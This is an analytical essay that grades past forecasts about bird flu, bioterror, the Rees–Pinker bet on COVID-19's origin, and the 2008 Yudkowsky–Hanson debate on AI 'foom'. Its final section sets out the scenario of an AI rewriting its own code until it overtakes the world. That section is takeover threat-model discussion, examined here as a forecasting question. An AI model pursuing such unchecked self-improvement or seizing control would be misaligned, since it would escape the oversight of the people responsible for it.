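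An early test was H7N9, a bird influenza virus that first appeared in people in China in March 2013. It caused 1,567 known cases and 615 deaths in six waves, the last in 2017. That year CDC gave it the highest pandemic risk score of any virus it had assessed. No pandemic followed, and human cases almost stopped. The score was meant only to set priorities, so this does not count as a failed prediction. But that also makes it hard to say what result would show that a ranking was poor.

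Other programmes looked beyond influenza. PREDICT, which the American government's development agency began in 2009, sampled wild animals in dozens of countries and found about 1,000 previously unknown viruses. In 2018 supporters of a larger successor, the Global Virome Project, proposed searching for most of the estimated 1.67 million undiscovered viruses in mammals and birds, at a cost of more than $1 billion. Researchers also mapped where new diseases had emerged since the 1940s, hoping to predict where the next would start.

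In *Pandemics: spend on surveillance, not prediction* (2018), the evolutionary biologists Edward Holmes, Andrew Rambaut and Kristian Andersen accepted that surveys of animal viruses would teach biologists a lot, but thought them of little practical use against outbreaks. Only about 250 viruses were known to infect people, and few of those had caused large epidemics, so researchers had very few examples from which to learn what makes a virus dangerous. A list of animal viruses would not show which could spread between people. They also worried that exaggerated promises would reduce public trust in scientists. They wanted the money spent on monitoring people for infections, especially where they live close to animals, and on sequencing whatever made them ill.

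Both the searchers and the sceptics could cite COVID-19 as evidence. Surveys had found relatives of the virus in bats, so the searchers had been looking in a relevant place. But nobody had singled out the virus that caused the pandemic, and the findings did not lead to a vaccine or a plan. Chatham House mostly agrees with the sceptics. It considers maps of past outbreaks unreliable predictors, and thinks a library of animal viruses would at best help trace a new disease after it appeared.

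The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because surveillance also depends on forecasts. Perlman argues that surveillance must be focused, or it will produce more information than anyone can use. To focus it, someone has to judge which places and animals are most likely to matter. Mistakes in this kind of forecast do less harm, since a clinic in the wrong district may still pick up a new disease when it arrives there, while a vaccine against the wrong virus may be useless.

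In 2018, WHO allowed for unlisted routes to a pandemic by adding "Disease X" to its list of diseases that most urgently needed research, which already included Ebola, Lassa fever, Nipah, SARS and MERS. Disease X stood for a serious international epidemic caused by a pathogen not yet known to cause disease in people. COVID-19 fits that description, although it was also closely related to a disease already on the list. Nobody can make a vaccine against an unknown pathogen, but governments can pay for vaccine methods, laboratories and trial plans that would work for many pathogens.

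In 2024 WHO shifted its focus from single pathogens towards whole families. More than 200 scientists assessed 1,652 pathogens, covering 28 families of viruses and a group of bacteria. They recommended studying representative members, called prototype pathogens, so that the knowledge could be applied to undiscovered relatives. A family is at least as likely to cause the next pandemic as any one of its members, so naming a family is safer than naming a single virus. It is also less precise, since a vaccine for one member may not protect against another.

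Perlman's forecasts show the same trade-off. Perlman predicts broadly that the next pandemic will come from an animal virus that infects the airways, and more narrowly that if it is a coronavirus, it will not belong to the group that includes the viruses that cause SARS and COVID-19. The narrower forecast would be more useful to a vaccine maker but could more easily be wrong.

### H5N1 in 2026

H5N1 is now far more widespread than it was in 2005. In early 2024 it appeared in American dairy cattle, which had hardly featured in earlier forecasts. By 1 March 2026 it had been found in 1,088 herds in 19 states, after at least four separate jumps into cattle, according to an assessment by the UN's food agency, WHO and the World Organisation for Animal Health (FAO/WHO/WOAH, 2026). By then the virus had reached every continent except Oceania. In July it was in wild birds in three Australian states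 (ESWI, *WHO Western Pacific Avian Influenza Weekly Update Number 1054*, 2026).

Human cases have not risen in step. WHO's *Cumulative number of confirmed human cases for avian influenza A(H5N1)* (2026) gives these worldwide totals, up to March 2026:

| Period | Cases | Deaths | Share who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003–2009 | 468 | 282 | 60% |
| 2010–2014 | 233 | 125 | 54% |
| 2015–2019 | 160 | 48 | 30% |
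| 2020–2024 | 102 | 10 | 10% |
| 2025 | 30 | 12 | 40% |
| Early 2026 | 4 | 1 | 25% |

The death rate for 2020–2024 is low largely because of cases in the United States, where most infections since 2024 have been mild. The count also includes some people who tested positive without symptoms. The death rate rose again in 2025, when fewer cases were American. The periods are hard to compare because they involved different strains of the virus and different ways of finding patients.

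CDC's *H5 Bird Flu Update* (2026), dated 23 November, reports 75 human cases and three deaths in the United States since 2024, with no known spread between people. The latest death was in Washington state, where officials had found 33 infected dairy herds in less than four weeks, according to KSL's *Washington reports first US bird flu death of 2026* (2026).

CDC rates the risk to the public as low. FAO, WHO and WOAH also rate the global public risk as low, and the risk to people who often handle infected animals as low to moderate. The three organizations say that the current viruses would need further genetic changes to spread efficiently between people through the air, and that their assessment could change rapidly. These ratings describe the danger from the viruses now circulating, not the probability of a pandemic over the next five or ten years, so a low rating is compatible with serious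 concern about the future.

Jennifer Nuzzo, who directs the Pandemic Center at Brown University, said in Scripps News' *Bird flu outbreak raises pandemic concerns as virus spreads across US farms* that H5N1 had been at the top of the worry list for 25 years, and that its spread during the human flu season made it more likely to exchange genes with human flu viruses. Nuzzo also told KSL that the picture of the virus was the "murkiest it's ever been", because states monitor farm workers so differently. The workers' union says many of them are reluctant to report symptoms because they fear immigration enforcement. The number of known cases may therefore be well below the true number.

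*Bird Flu*, a collection of forecasts, includes one forecaster who started from a base rate of 4% a year for an influenza pandemic, or about one every 25 years, and lowered it to 3.5% because avian influenza had not spread widely among people before. Another thought that if H5N1 were going to cause a pandemic, it would already have done so, which is very close to the argument Webster and colleagues had called complacent. That forecaster named two signs that would raise the estimate: significant infection in pigs, and several untraceable cases found by random hospital screening. In late 2024 the United States had isolated cases in pigs and in patients with no known contact with animals, but nothing on that scale. No H5N1 pandemic has followed, so the low forecasts have done well so far, but a few years without one provide little evidence about whether 1% or 4% a year is the better estimate.

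### What almost thirty years without an H5N1 pandemic shows

The twenty years from 2006 passed without efficient spread of bird flu between people, which is strong evidence against some of the forecasts of 2005 and only weak evidence against others. If the medical experts' figure of 15% for three years had stayed correct, the chance of twenty years without such spread would be about one in three, so the outcome is unremarkable. If the figure had been 50% for every three years, a modest reading of "very likely" and "soon", that chance would be about 1%. Narain's claim that the pandemic was only a matter of time had no date, so no number of years without one can refute it.

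The record's implications for the future are less clear. Only influenza viruses of the H1, H2 and H3 types are known to have caused pandemics, so H5 viruses may face some barrier that biologists do not yet understand. Each year that people are exposed to H5 viruses without a pandemic makes such a barrier a little more likely. But scientists have identified the virus behind very few influenza pandemics, and H5N1 has kept changing. The viruses in American cows differ from those in Hong Kong's markets in 1997, and they reach people in a new way, so experience with the older strains is only partly relevant.

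Fineberg raises the possibility that deadly bird viruses infected scattered groups of people many times in earlier centuries without anyone noticing and without causing a pandemic. If so, the 1997 cases were less ominous than they seemed to the first people able to detect such infections. Nobody knows how often this happened, so the share of such episodes that end in a pandemic is also unknown.

People have also acted to stop bird flu from spreading. Hong Kong's cull eliminated the version that had killed six people, and Japan, South Korea and Malaysia cleared the virus from their poultry soon after it arrived. Precautions that the forecasts encouraged may be part of the reason there has been no bird flu pandemic. Human immunity may have helped as well. FAO, WHO and WOAH find that people have hardly any immunity to the virus's H5 protein but some to N1, its other main surface protein, which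 human H1N1 viruses also carry. They do not yet know how much protection this gives. If it is substantial, descendants of the H1N1 virus that unexpectedly caused the 2009 pandemic may now be making a bird flu pandemic less likely or less severe.

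## Forecasts of bioterrorism and laboratory accidents

The bird flu forecasts were about a virus that might change by itself, but other forecasters expected people to cause a disaster by attacking with a pathogen or letting one escape. In 2002 the astronomer Martin Rees bet that a biological attack or accident would cause a million casualties by 2020, and the psychologist Steven Pinker later bet against him. In 2008 an American commission forecast that terrorists would probably use a weapon of mass destruction within five years.

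### The commission's forecast for 2013

Congress created the Commission on the Prevention of Weapons of Mass Destruction Proliferation and Terrorism in 2007. Its nine members had 180 days and full access to government officials. One of them, the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison, described the work in *Testimony to the House Armed Services Committee* (2009), published by Harvard's Belfer Center. Most members had some background in the subject but were not experts. They and their staff talked to more than 250 experts. The chairs decided at the start to aim for a unanimous report.

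That report, *World at Risk*, appeared in December 2008. In the first sentence of its summary, the commission wrote that "unless the world community acts decisively and with greater urgency", terrorists were "more likely than not" to use a weapon of mass destruction "somewhere in the world by the end of 2013". The Cato Institute's *Predicting Alarmism* and the Arms Control Association's *WMD Commission Issues Findings* both quote the forecast without that condition. The commission also thought a biological weapon more likely than a nuclear one.

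The WMD Commission's chairmen gave four reasons for the forecast in a later progress report, *Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism* (2010). Terrorists were trying to get weapons of mass destruction. These weapons suited groups that wanted to do far more damage than their own strength allowed. Al-Qaeda had a worldwide network and would be able to make biological weapons if it recruited skilled scientists. Nuclear material and biotechnology were spreading quickly, which gave terrorists more opportunities.

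These are reasons to worry, but they don't establish a probability. The point about al-Qaeda depends on the recruitment happening, and the chairmen did not estimate how likely that was. The Cato Institute objected that in more than 100 pages the commission never explained how it arrived at "more likely than not", except to say that it had talked to many experts.

It was also unclear what would count as an attack. Henry Sokolski, a member of the commission, told the Arms Control Association that the forecast depended on a government estimate in which the attack might be a single letter bomb killing one person or several. Bob Graham, the chairman, had already argued for taking small attacks seriously. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people, but the panic and the investigation cost billions of dollars.

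No terrorist had killed large numbers of people with a biological or nuclear weapon by the end of 2013. In April of that year, mail screeners intercepted letters to President Obama and a senator that contained ricin, a poison from castor beans, and nobody fell ill. Those letters might make the forecast correct on the loosest reading, but few people who read it in 2008 would have thought it was about something so small.

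One period without an attack is weak evidence against such a forecast, but Allison's longer record is more informative. According to the Cato Institute, Allison warned in 1995 that without a determined programme of action there was every reason to expect nuclear terrorism against American targets before the decade ended. In 2004 Allison wrote that a nuclear attack on America was more likely than not in the next ten years, and in 2006 repeated the forecast, again for the next ten years. Allison (2018), in *Nuclear Terrorism*, put the chance of a successful nuclear attack in the decade from 2015 at better than even.

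All of those periods have now ended without such an attack. If the chance of an attack had been at least even in the late 1990s, in the decade from 2004 and in the decade from 2015, the chance of all three passing without one would have been at most one in eight. This suggests, but does not prove, that the estimates were too high. The earlier warnings also assumed that policy would not change, and all of them were about nuclear attacks, which the commission considered the less likely kind.

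### Did the warning prevent the attack?

In the subtitle of a 2018 piece, Allison asked whether the world had beaten the odds or changed them. People who warn of a disaster often want to be wrong. If the mayor in the harbour example had strengthened the sea wall after hearing the engineer, a year without a breach would not show that the engineer had misjudged the old wall.

Allison's 2004 book called a nuclear attack both inevitable and preventable. Those claims are consistent if "inevitable" means inevitable on the present course, though critics complained that an attack could not be both. The commission's forecast had the same form, and it is reasonable to think an attack likely without new measures and unlikely with them. But such a forecast can be scored only if someone can tell whether governments took the measures.

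The commission's own interim assessment does not help the prevention defence much. In January 2010 the chairmen gave the government an F, the mark for no attention or action, for its ability to respond quickly to a biological attack, and wrote that the risk had continued to grow. They saw progress in preventing attacks and serious work on nuclear security, but they plainly did not believe that governments had met the condition for the kind of attack they thought most likely. Anyone making that defence must therefore rely mainly on what happened in the remaining four years.

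Al-Qaeda did become much weaker in those years. In a 9/11 Memorial (2018) interview, Allison said that the reaction to the 2001 attacks had largely destroyed the group most determined to outdo those attacks. In January 2009 he had testified that al-Qaeda was regrouping and reopening training camps, so its decline may well have lowered the risk. However, the campaign against al-Qaeda began seven years before *World at Risk*, so it could explain why no attack came even if the commission's warning made no difference.

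Allison also testified that a checklist of measures would reduce the risk of nuclear terrorism to nearly zero. Governments were to secure all nuclear weapons and materials within four years, stop any new national enrichment of uranium and reverse North Korea's weapons programme. North Korea tested another bomb in February 2013, and Iran kept enriching uranium. No nuclear attack followed, although the measures governments did carry out may have helped prevent one.

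Better evidence would come from what terrorists tried to do and why they stopped:

| Where to look | If prevention worked | If the forecast was too high |
|---|---|---|
| Foiled plots | Police catch groups that have trained staff, a dangerous strain and a workable way to spread it | The plots are crude, or fail without any help from the police |
| Timing | Serious attempts become rarer after particular measures | Serious attempts were already rare |
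| Countries with weak defences | Attacks still happen there | These countries are quiet too |
| Captured records and interrogations | Members gave up because of arrests or because they could not get materials | Members found the work too hard or never put much effort into it |

The comparison between countries is especially useful because the commission forecast an attack anywhere in the world, and American precautions could not protect every city. The Cato Institute pointed to research by the arms control specialist Milton Leitenberg on terrorists' "utterly failed efforts" to develop biological weapons, which also suggests that the forecast was too high. But the public record probably understates how often attacks were prevented, because governments keep some foiled plots secret and a group that expects to be caught may give up before there is a plot to discover.

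The public evidence better supports the explanation that the commission overestimated the risk from biological weapons. This would be easier to judge if the commission had given two probabilities in 2008, one for an attack if governments carried out a stated list of measures by a stated date and one if they did not.

### The bet on "bioterror or bioerror"

Rees made his prediction on Long Bets, a website where people bet on socially important events and the winnings go to charity. *Wagering on catastrophe* (Rees and Pinker, 2021) gives the prediction as "bioterror or bioerror will lead to one million casualties in a single event". The casualties had to occur within a six-month period starting no later than 31 December 2020. Pinker accepted the bet in 2017, with a stake of $400.

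Ostertag's *All We Have Is Each Other* quotes the definitions. A bioerror has the same effect as a terrorist attack but happens inadvertently. Casualties should ideally include people who needed hospital treatment and exclude deaths that the pathogen caused only indirectly. The version in Rees's book *Our Final Hour*, quoted in Hennessy's *Sir Martin Rees and His Thousand-Dollar Bet*, was stricter and required a million deaths.

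Rees argued that by 2020 thousands or even millions of people would be able to cause a biological catastrophe. Others now make this argument about people with help from chatbots. Rees worried about organised terrorists and about "individual weirdos" like those who write computer viruses. He expected regulations to work about as well as drug laws. Biotechnology equipment is small and has peaceful uses, unlike the large, conspicuous equipment needed to make a nuclear weapon. Rees also thought that rare, extreme events dominate the total risk, so many years of steady progress could make people feel safer than they are.

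Pinker replied that people treat pessimists as serious and optimists as naive, which distorts the odds they give. He thought that an extreme and specific kind of event that had never happened probably would not happen in the next few years. Few people want senseless destruction, and only a fraction of those have the knowledge, skill and discipline to engineer a dangerous virus. In the joint article, he added that complicated plots tend to fail because of mishaps, incompetence, defection and surveillance.

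Pinker's argument that there are few capable villains is a good one against forecasts of bioterror, but it does not apply to laboratory accidents, which may happen to competent people with good intentions. Such accidents also had a partial precedent in the mild influenza of 1977, which probably came from a laboratory.

The bet is weak evidence of how likely either man thought the event was, because the site allows only even odds, as Gwern explains in *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*. Pinker could sensibly accept whether he thought the chance was 1% or 40%. Rees "fervently hoped to lose", so he may not have bet purely on the odds. In 2017, Gwern counted more than three times as many false predictions as true ones among those that had expired on the site, which suggests that people who post there are generally too confident.

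COVID-19 easily passed the threshold. The science writer Matt Ridley, who favours a laboratory origin, gives figures of at least half a million confirmed deaths by the end of June 2020 and another 1.4 million by December. But Rees had worded the prediction to exclude natural pandemics, and Pinker would not have accepted the bet otherwise. Rees would therefore win if the virus had escaped from a laboratory but lose if it had come from an animal.

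Rees and Pinker discussed this by email in the first week of January 2021. Most experts then thought the virus had jumped from animals to people, which would have given Pinker the win. The two men agreed at once that they could not dismiss a leak from the Wuhan Institute of Virology, a laboratory in the city where the first known cases appeared, and they put off settling the bet. By June more scientists were taking that possibility seriously. In their article, Rees and Pinker wrote that the bet might never be settled, and that the world had been underprepared regardless of where the virus came from.

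### Where COVID-19 came from

The two main explanations are natural spillover, in which someone caught the virus from an animal in a setting unrelated to research, and a research-related accident. An accident need not have involved an engineered virus, since a scientist might have caught a natural one while collecting samples from bats.

The case for spillover centres on the Huanan market in Wuhan, which sold live wild animals. NPR's *Animal spillover?* (2026) describes two 2022 studies that found the earliest known cases clustered around the market. It also describes a 2024 study that found the virus and animals able to catch it had been in the same part of the market. The biologist Michael Worobey, who worked on these studies, put the chance that such a pattern would arise by coincidence after a laboratory leak at 1 in 10,000. But nobody has found an infected animal from the market. The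 physicist Weissman argues in *An Article in Science on Wet-Market Covid Origins is Unreliable* (2026) that several lines of evidence suggest the outbreak began earlier and somewhere else. The clustering of known cases could be misleading if doctors looked hardest for patients near the market.

Those who suspect an accident point out that the Wuhan institute was a leading centre for research on SARS-like bat viruses. Ridley adds that its scientists were party to a plan, made the year before the outbreak, to insert a furin cleavage site into such a virus. This feature helps SARS-CoV-2 infect human cells, and no other known virus in its group has it. Nobody has shown that the institute made such a virus. Al Jazeera's Arabic service (2026) reports that American intelligence agencies found signs of inadequate safety precautions at the institute. The agencies had no direct evidence that it held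 SARS-CoV-2 or a close enough ancestor before the pandemic, or that a particular accident started it.

Official bodies remain divided on the origin of COVID-19. U.S. Right to Know's *Newly released U.S. intelligence memo reveals plans for independent COVID origins study* describes a January 2025 memo that gives the positions of the American agencies. Hart's *The Lab-Leak Memos* gives the confidence levels of the three that lean towards a laboratory accident. WHO published its advisory group's conclusions in June 2025. Good Judgment's *Superforecasting the Origins of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2024) surveyed 54 people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments.

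| Who | When | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| FBI | Since 2021 | Research-related accident more likely (moderate confidence) |
| US Department of Energy | By 2023 | Research-related accident more likely (low confidence) |
| CIA | January 2025 | Research-related accident more likely (low confidence); previously undecided |
| Four other US agencies and the National Intelligence Council | Still in January 2025 | Natural spillover more likely |
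| House of Representatives subcommittee | December 2024 | A laboratory in Wuhan most likely |
| White House | 2025 | A laboratory leak |
| WHO's advisory group | June 2025 | Available evidence suggests natural spillover; no hypothesis ruled out |
| Good Judgment's forecasters | Early 2024 | 74% natural spillover, 25% research-related accident, 1% other |

News reports at the time said that the CIA's change was not based on new intelligence. Almost all the American agencies think the virus was not genetically engineered, and all of them reject the idea that it was a biological weapon. In June 2026 the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, released more documents and alleged that they linked American-funded research to the Wuhan institute. *US intelligence chief releases declassified COVID-19 records, alleges Fauci misled Congress* (Çebi Demir, 2026) reports that the agencies still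 had no definitive conclusion.

According to NPR, virologists who study the question are less divided than the agencies and mostly favour an animal origin. In Nature's *COVID's origins*, 23 members of the WHO group wrote in 2026 that most peer-reviewed evidence supports this view but that nobody can be certain without more data. China has not given WHO the requested early genetic sequences, details of animals on sale or laboratory safety records. WHO's director-general said in 2025 that neither WHO nor the group had seen other governments' intelligence reports, according to CIDRAP's *WHO adds XFG to SARS-CoV-2 variants under monitoring*.

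Good Judgment's forecasters roughly agreed on how often viruses jump from animals to people. They disagreed most about whether Chinese officials were covering up an accident or responding as an authoritarian government usually does to a crisis. Ten of the 54 thought an accident more likely. The group said its estimates would change with the discovery of an ancestor virus, a definite animal host, or records of Chinese researchers ordering DNA that unmistakably matched SARS-CoV-2, but none of these has appeared.

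### How the bet ended

In 2022 Rees and Pinker agreed on a substitute test, taken from a question on the forecasting site Metaculus. Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, two public health agencies from a list of 11 had stated that a laboratory leak was more likely than not. The question resolved as "no" on 2 January 2025, so Pinker won under that test.

Ridley went through the list of agencies in December 2024 and found that most had taken no position and that one, Public Health England, no longer existed. The list left out the FBI, the Department of Energy and the CIA, and the CIA changed its position a few weeks after the deadline. In practice, the test mostly measured whether health agencies would comment at all, so it did not answer the original question.

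Pinker did not think that winning proved him right. He told Ridley that he would put the chance of a laboratory leak at 0.6, so he thought it more likely than not that the prediction he had bet against had come true. Pinker (2024) explains in *Betting men* that the bet had no strict rules because neither bettor had expected events to be so "causally ambiguous".

Another bet on the origin of COVID-19 was also settled by a substitute test, a poll of superforecasters. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 446* reports that its writer won $250,000 in 2026 by betting that new evidence over two years would not make superforecasters favour a laboratory leak. A repeat poll gave about the same result as before. The writer admits that the bet was at least as much about how rarely decisive evidence appears years after an event, and how rarely people change their minds without it, as about the origin of the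 virus.

### Asking about the outcome and the route separately

Rees and Pinker could have avoided much of this trouble by using two separate questions. The first would be whether any single outbreak would cause a million casualties within a six-month period starting by the end of 2020, and the answer was clearly yes before the deadline. The second would be whether human action had caused the outbreak. For that question, they would specify who decides, by what date, and what happens if those people cannot tell.

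Two questions would also have shown how much Rees and Pinker agreed. Both considered natural pandemics an ever-present threat and disagreed only about attacks and accidents. The pandemic's huge death toll supports Rees over Pinker only if the virus came from research. Yet someone who heard in 2017 that Pinker was betting against a biological disaster with a million casualties could easily have taken it as reassurance about pandemics in general.

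Suppose a forecaster in 2017 had given an 8% chance of such an outbreak from any source and a 2% chance of one caused by human action. Judges could have scored the 8% forecast in 2020. For the 2% forecast, they could wait, cancel the question or give partial credit based on a panel's estimate. Partial credit depends heavily on who is on the panel: Good Judgment's forecasters put the chance of a research accident at 25%, while Pinker put it at 60%. The question's writers should therefore name the panel before any outbreak occurs.

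The commission's forecast also needed to be split into separate questions. The first, on the outcome, would have set a minimum number of deaths, which would have excluded Sokolski's letter bomb. The second, on the route, would have been whether the weapon was biological or nuclear. The third would have been whether governments had taken the measures the commission wanted.

Asking separate questions does not make the origin of a virus easier to discover. Hospital planners can manage without knowing it, because patients need beds wherever the virus came from. But a government deciding whether to restrict risky virus research needs an estimate of the route, and may have to decide while that estimate is still disputed.

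## The expectation that AI would take off by rewriting itself

In 2008 the bloggers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson spent months arguing about how machines would overtake human thinking, which both expected to happen, probably within the century. Yudkowsky, who worked at the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expected one program to improve its own code until it surpassed everyone else. Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, expected many people and firms to make the advance together, perhaps by copying human brains onto computers. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts, a live debate from 2011 and later summaries. Yudkowsky called the sudden rise "foom" and said it would take weeks or hours.

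### Why a program might take off

Yudkowsky built on the mathematician I. J. Good's idea that a machine better than its makers at designing machines can design a still better one, which can do the same again. Good called this an intelligence explosion.

Yudkowsky explained the effect using the example of a bond. Someone who spends the interest receives the same amount every year, so total earnings after t years are y = m·t. Someone who reinvests the interest earns interest on it too, so the investment grows at a rate proportional to its size, dy/dt = m·y, and the growth is exponential. He argued that history had so far been more like the first case. Evolution produced human brains, which produced science and technology while hardly changing themselves, and people did not use that technology to redesign the brain. An AI that could rewrite its own methods of thinking would be more like the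 second case, because its improvements would help it make further ones.

Yudkowsky did not believe that such equations could predict what a real AI would do. He used them to argue that steady, moderate progress was unlikely, because a closed loop tends either to die out or to explode. In a nuclear pile, if each neutron leads to 0.9994 new ones, the reaction shrinks to about a quarter of one per cent of its size after 10,000 rounds, but if each leads to 1.0006, it grows about 400-fold. In existing programs that improved themselves, the improvement had always died out. A compiler that makes other programs run faster can speed itself up once, by perhaps 50%, but repeating the process brings no further gain. Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1980s, improved some of its own rules for a while and then stalled. Yudkowsky expected a more capable program to cross the threshold at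 which self-improvement keeps growing instead of dying out.

Yudkowsky's main evidence that the threshold might be close was a comparison between humans and chimpanzees. The human brain is only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, and our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees about five million years ago, yet only humans do science. He concluded that a few changes in design can matter enormously and need little extra computing power. In 2011 he guessed that researchers were about ten major insights short of understanding intelligence, and that one or two might be enough for a program to overtake the world. He also guessed that a mind of roughly human ability could run on an ordinary desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps 1996, though he said there were "no real numbers behind it".

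All this made it plausible that a small team could make AI take off, a scenario Yudkowsky described with a borrowed phrase, "a brain in a box in a basement". A few clever programmers would add their own insights to published research and build a program just good enough to take over the work of improving itself. When someone in the 2011 audience asked whether the team would release anything along the way, Yudkowsky replied that the basement would have no windows, meaning that the team would work in secret.

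### What Hanson expected

Hanson gave this scenario a small chance and was glad that someone was working on it. But he thought useful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community. His example was Douglas Engelbart's group, which he thought should have taken off if any team could. Engelbart saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, which would then help them build even better ones. In 1968 his group demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand professionals. It lost most of its funding a few years later and broke up. Its ideas spread widely, but the group never became unusually productive, even at making tools.

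He also used a kind of base rate. Over the last few million years, dozens of things that affect growth had come and gone, but growth had sped up suddenly and lastingly only three times, with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. Each time, the gains were more widely shared because it became easier for others to copy the leaders. He concluded that another new factor, such as software that edits itself, was unlikely to cause a fourth jump and even less likely to give one team control of the world. Yudkowsky answered that past growth had happened without the feedback loop, so it could not show what the loop would do. Hanson thought arguments built on newly invented concepts were easy to fit to the past and should carry little weight until people had used them to predict something.

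Hanson named routes too. He admired Cyc, the project Lenat started after Eurisko, in which staff entered common-sense facts into a database by hand. Lenat had concluded that programs learn slowly because they know so little, and Hanson found this reasonable. Hanson also thought brain emulation was slightly more likely to come first than AI written by programmers. Engineers would scan a brain in fine detail, work out how its cells behave and run the model on a computer. In Haggstrom's (2013) summary, people could then copy minds cheaply, which would quickly transform the labour market and the whole economy.

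Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Hanson's AI revolution as gradual, like the agricultural and industrial ones. That is a fair description of how he thought inventions accumulate, but it makes him and Yudkowsky sound further apart on speed than they were. Hanson agreed that the world economy might start growing very fast. He also allowed that brain emulations could arrive abruptly if computers were already cheap when someone worked out how to model brain cells. The question for him was "how local will it be?"

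### What produced capable AI instead

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values. A training procedure, rather than a developer, sets these values by changing them little by little until the network does well on a large number of examples. The approach was decades old when it began to outperform its rivals. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 essay grading the debate, dates the change to AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. AlexNet's developers wrote their code for graphics chips, which let them train a much larger network than they otherwise could have, in about a week. From then until 2020, the computing power used in training doubled every six months, increasing by a factor of about 65,000.

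Developers then trained networks on a large share of everything people have written. The resulting language models, such as GPT-3 and GPT-4, could translate, write programs and answer questions on most subjects, although nobody had built a separate part for each skill. People chose the design, wrote the training procedure and bought the chips, so the models did not get these abilities by redesigning themselves. AI systems have since taken on a growing share of AI research. This may be a later and different form of the route Yudkowsky predicted, but it began after the models already had broad abilities.

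Neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson had singled out this route. In 2011 Yudkowsky said that building a mind was not a problem to "throw warm computers at". Hanson came closer that year, writing that most successes in AI come when hardware gets cheap enough "to implement old methods more vigorously", and that future minds would owe their powers mainly to knowledge and computing resources. But the knowledge project he admired relied on people typing in facts, whereas the networks learned facts from ordinary text.

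### Grading the debate

The grader considered only claims from the debate book, to avoid picking out either man's best or worst moments from years of writing, and only those on which strong evidence had appeared by 2023. For each claim, the grader asked which of the two views would have left a believer more surprised by what happened.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | The 2023 grade |
|---|---|---|---|
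| Is Cyc a promising approach? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky, clearly |
| Which comes first, AI or brain emulation? | AI | Emulation, by a small margin | Yudkowsky, but both were very unsure |
| Can AI systems easily share what they have learned? | No | Yes, as designs become more alike | Hanson |
| Do improvements in one project help others? | Mostly not | Yes | Hanson |
| Do algorithms matter much more than computing power? | Yes | No | Hanson |
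| Can a good design do without human knowledge? | Largely | No | Unclear, perhaps slightly Hanson |
| Do simple designs work across many fields? | He later said he had predicted this | He did not clearly deny it | Depends on the reading |

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* concludes that Hanson probably did a little better overall, though the verdict could range from "about the same" to "Hanson does much better" depending on how one weights the topics. The grader put most weight on computing power, because someone who believed Yudkowsky in 2008 would have found the next fifteen years of ever larger training runs very strange.

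The totals don't show that Hanson lost on both of the routes he had named, Cyc and emulation, but won on general expectations that he took from the history of technology. One was that a new field starts with many incompatible designs and then settles on a few, and most AI developers did settle on neural networks, largely on a single type, the transformer. Yudkowsky did best when rejecting Hanson's routes, and both men were better at seeing what was wrong with the other's route than at finding the right one.

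### The case for Yudkowsky

Yudkowsky has claimed several times that events supported his view. His first big example was AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It surpassed all human players without seeing any human games, which seemed to show that a good design could do without centuries of accumulated knowledge. Hanson replied that this was very weak evidence, since he had always accepted that a program for one narrow task might progress quickly without such knowledge. Later systems are evidence against this idea. DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II needed records of human games to get started, and language models depend almost completely on human writing.

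His second example was GPT-3. Yudkowsky said that Hanson would not have expected one fairly simple network to be useful in so many fields, and that he himself had argued for something like it in the debate. The grader searched the book for the argument Yudkowsky remembered, that the human brain has no special region for designing cars, and could not find it. Yudkowsky did say there that an AI that could replace a scientist could also learn many other jobs. That claim is about the range of the AI's abilities, which a very complicated program could also have.

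Even so, the general point is strong. Several readers of the grading thought Hanson was graded too leniently. His praise for Cyc fits the view that engineers build intelligence piece by piece, with separate knowledge for each subject. Someone with that view in 2008 would hardly have expected one training method to produce a program that writes both poems and software. His praise was graded as an error about one project, but it could as easily be graded as an error about what intelligence is made of.

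Readers also challenged the points that Hanson won. On sharing, some objected that developers usually train each new model from scratch and can't simply transfer one language model's knowledge to another. Others replied that developers connect language models to image models, train small models on the answers of large ones and sometimes merge two networks by averaging their values, though the networks generally need a common starting point. On computing power, one reader suggested that if someone had sent today's research papers back to 2008 without today's chips, researchers might have got a long way, because they would have known what to build and why to buy the hardware. That may be true, but it doesn't support the prediction about a desktop computer, because even start-ups that try to be frugal now use machines that would have been the most powerful in the world in 2008.

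It is harder to say who was right about improvements than the table suggests. Yudkowsky wrote that improvements would stay within one project if future AI projects had designs as incompatible as those he saw around him. That condition did not hold, but the conditional claim may still be correct. Hanson correctly expected the variety of designs to shrink, whereas Yudkowsky expected it to last.

### Where the words were too loose

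During the debate, Hanson said that scoring a forecast requires a probability for each item and someone else's forecast of the same items for comparison. He was discussing another futurist's predictions, but his own debate with Yudkowsky mostly doesn't meet those requirements. Yudkowsky called a fast, local takeoff "likely" and Hanson called it possible but not very likely, which could have meant 60% and 15%, or 90% and 1%. Neither gave a date. Yudkowsky placed the takeoff "at some point in the development of Artificial Intelligence", which is as hard to refute as the claim that a bird flu pandemic was only a matter of time.

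The word "insight" made the forecasts hardest to grade, because people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about who predicted them. Yudkowsky expected progress to come from a few deep insights, and Hanson from a great many small ones. The transformer might be one of Yudkowsky's ten insights, or it might be a rearrangement of older parts, which is how Hanson said veteran researchers saw most new designs. The grader sided with Hanson partly because Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had described GPT-4 as a hundred small improvements on GPT-3. One reader replied that the main difference was more computing power, and that within a few years someone would match GPT-4 with short, simple code.

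"Content" is nearly as vague. Hanson said that minds need a vast stock of it, and language models do. But if the word covers both Lenat's hand-written database and the raw text of the internet, it covers two opposite ways of building an AI, and only training on internet text worked.

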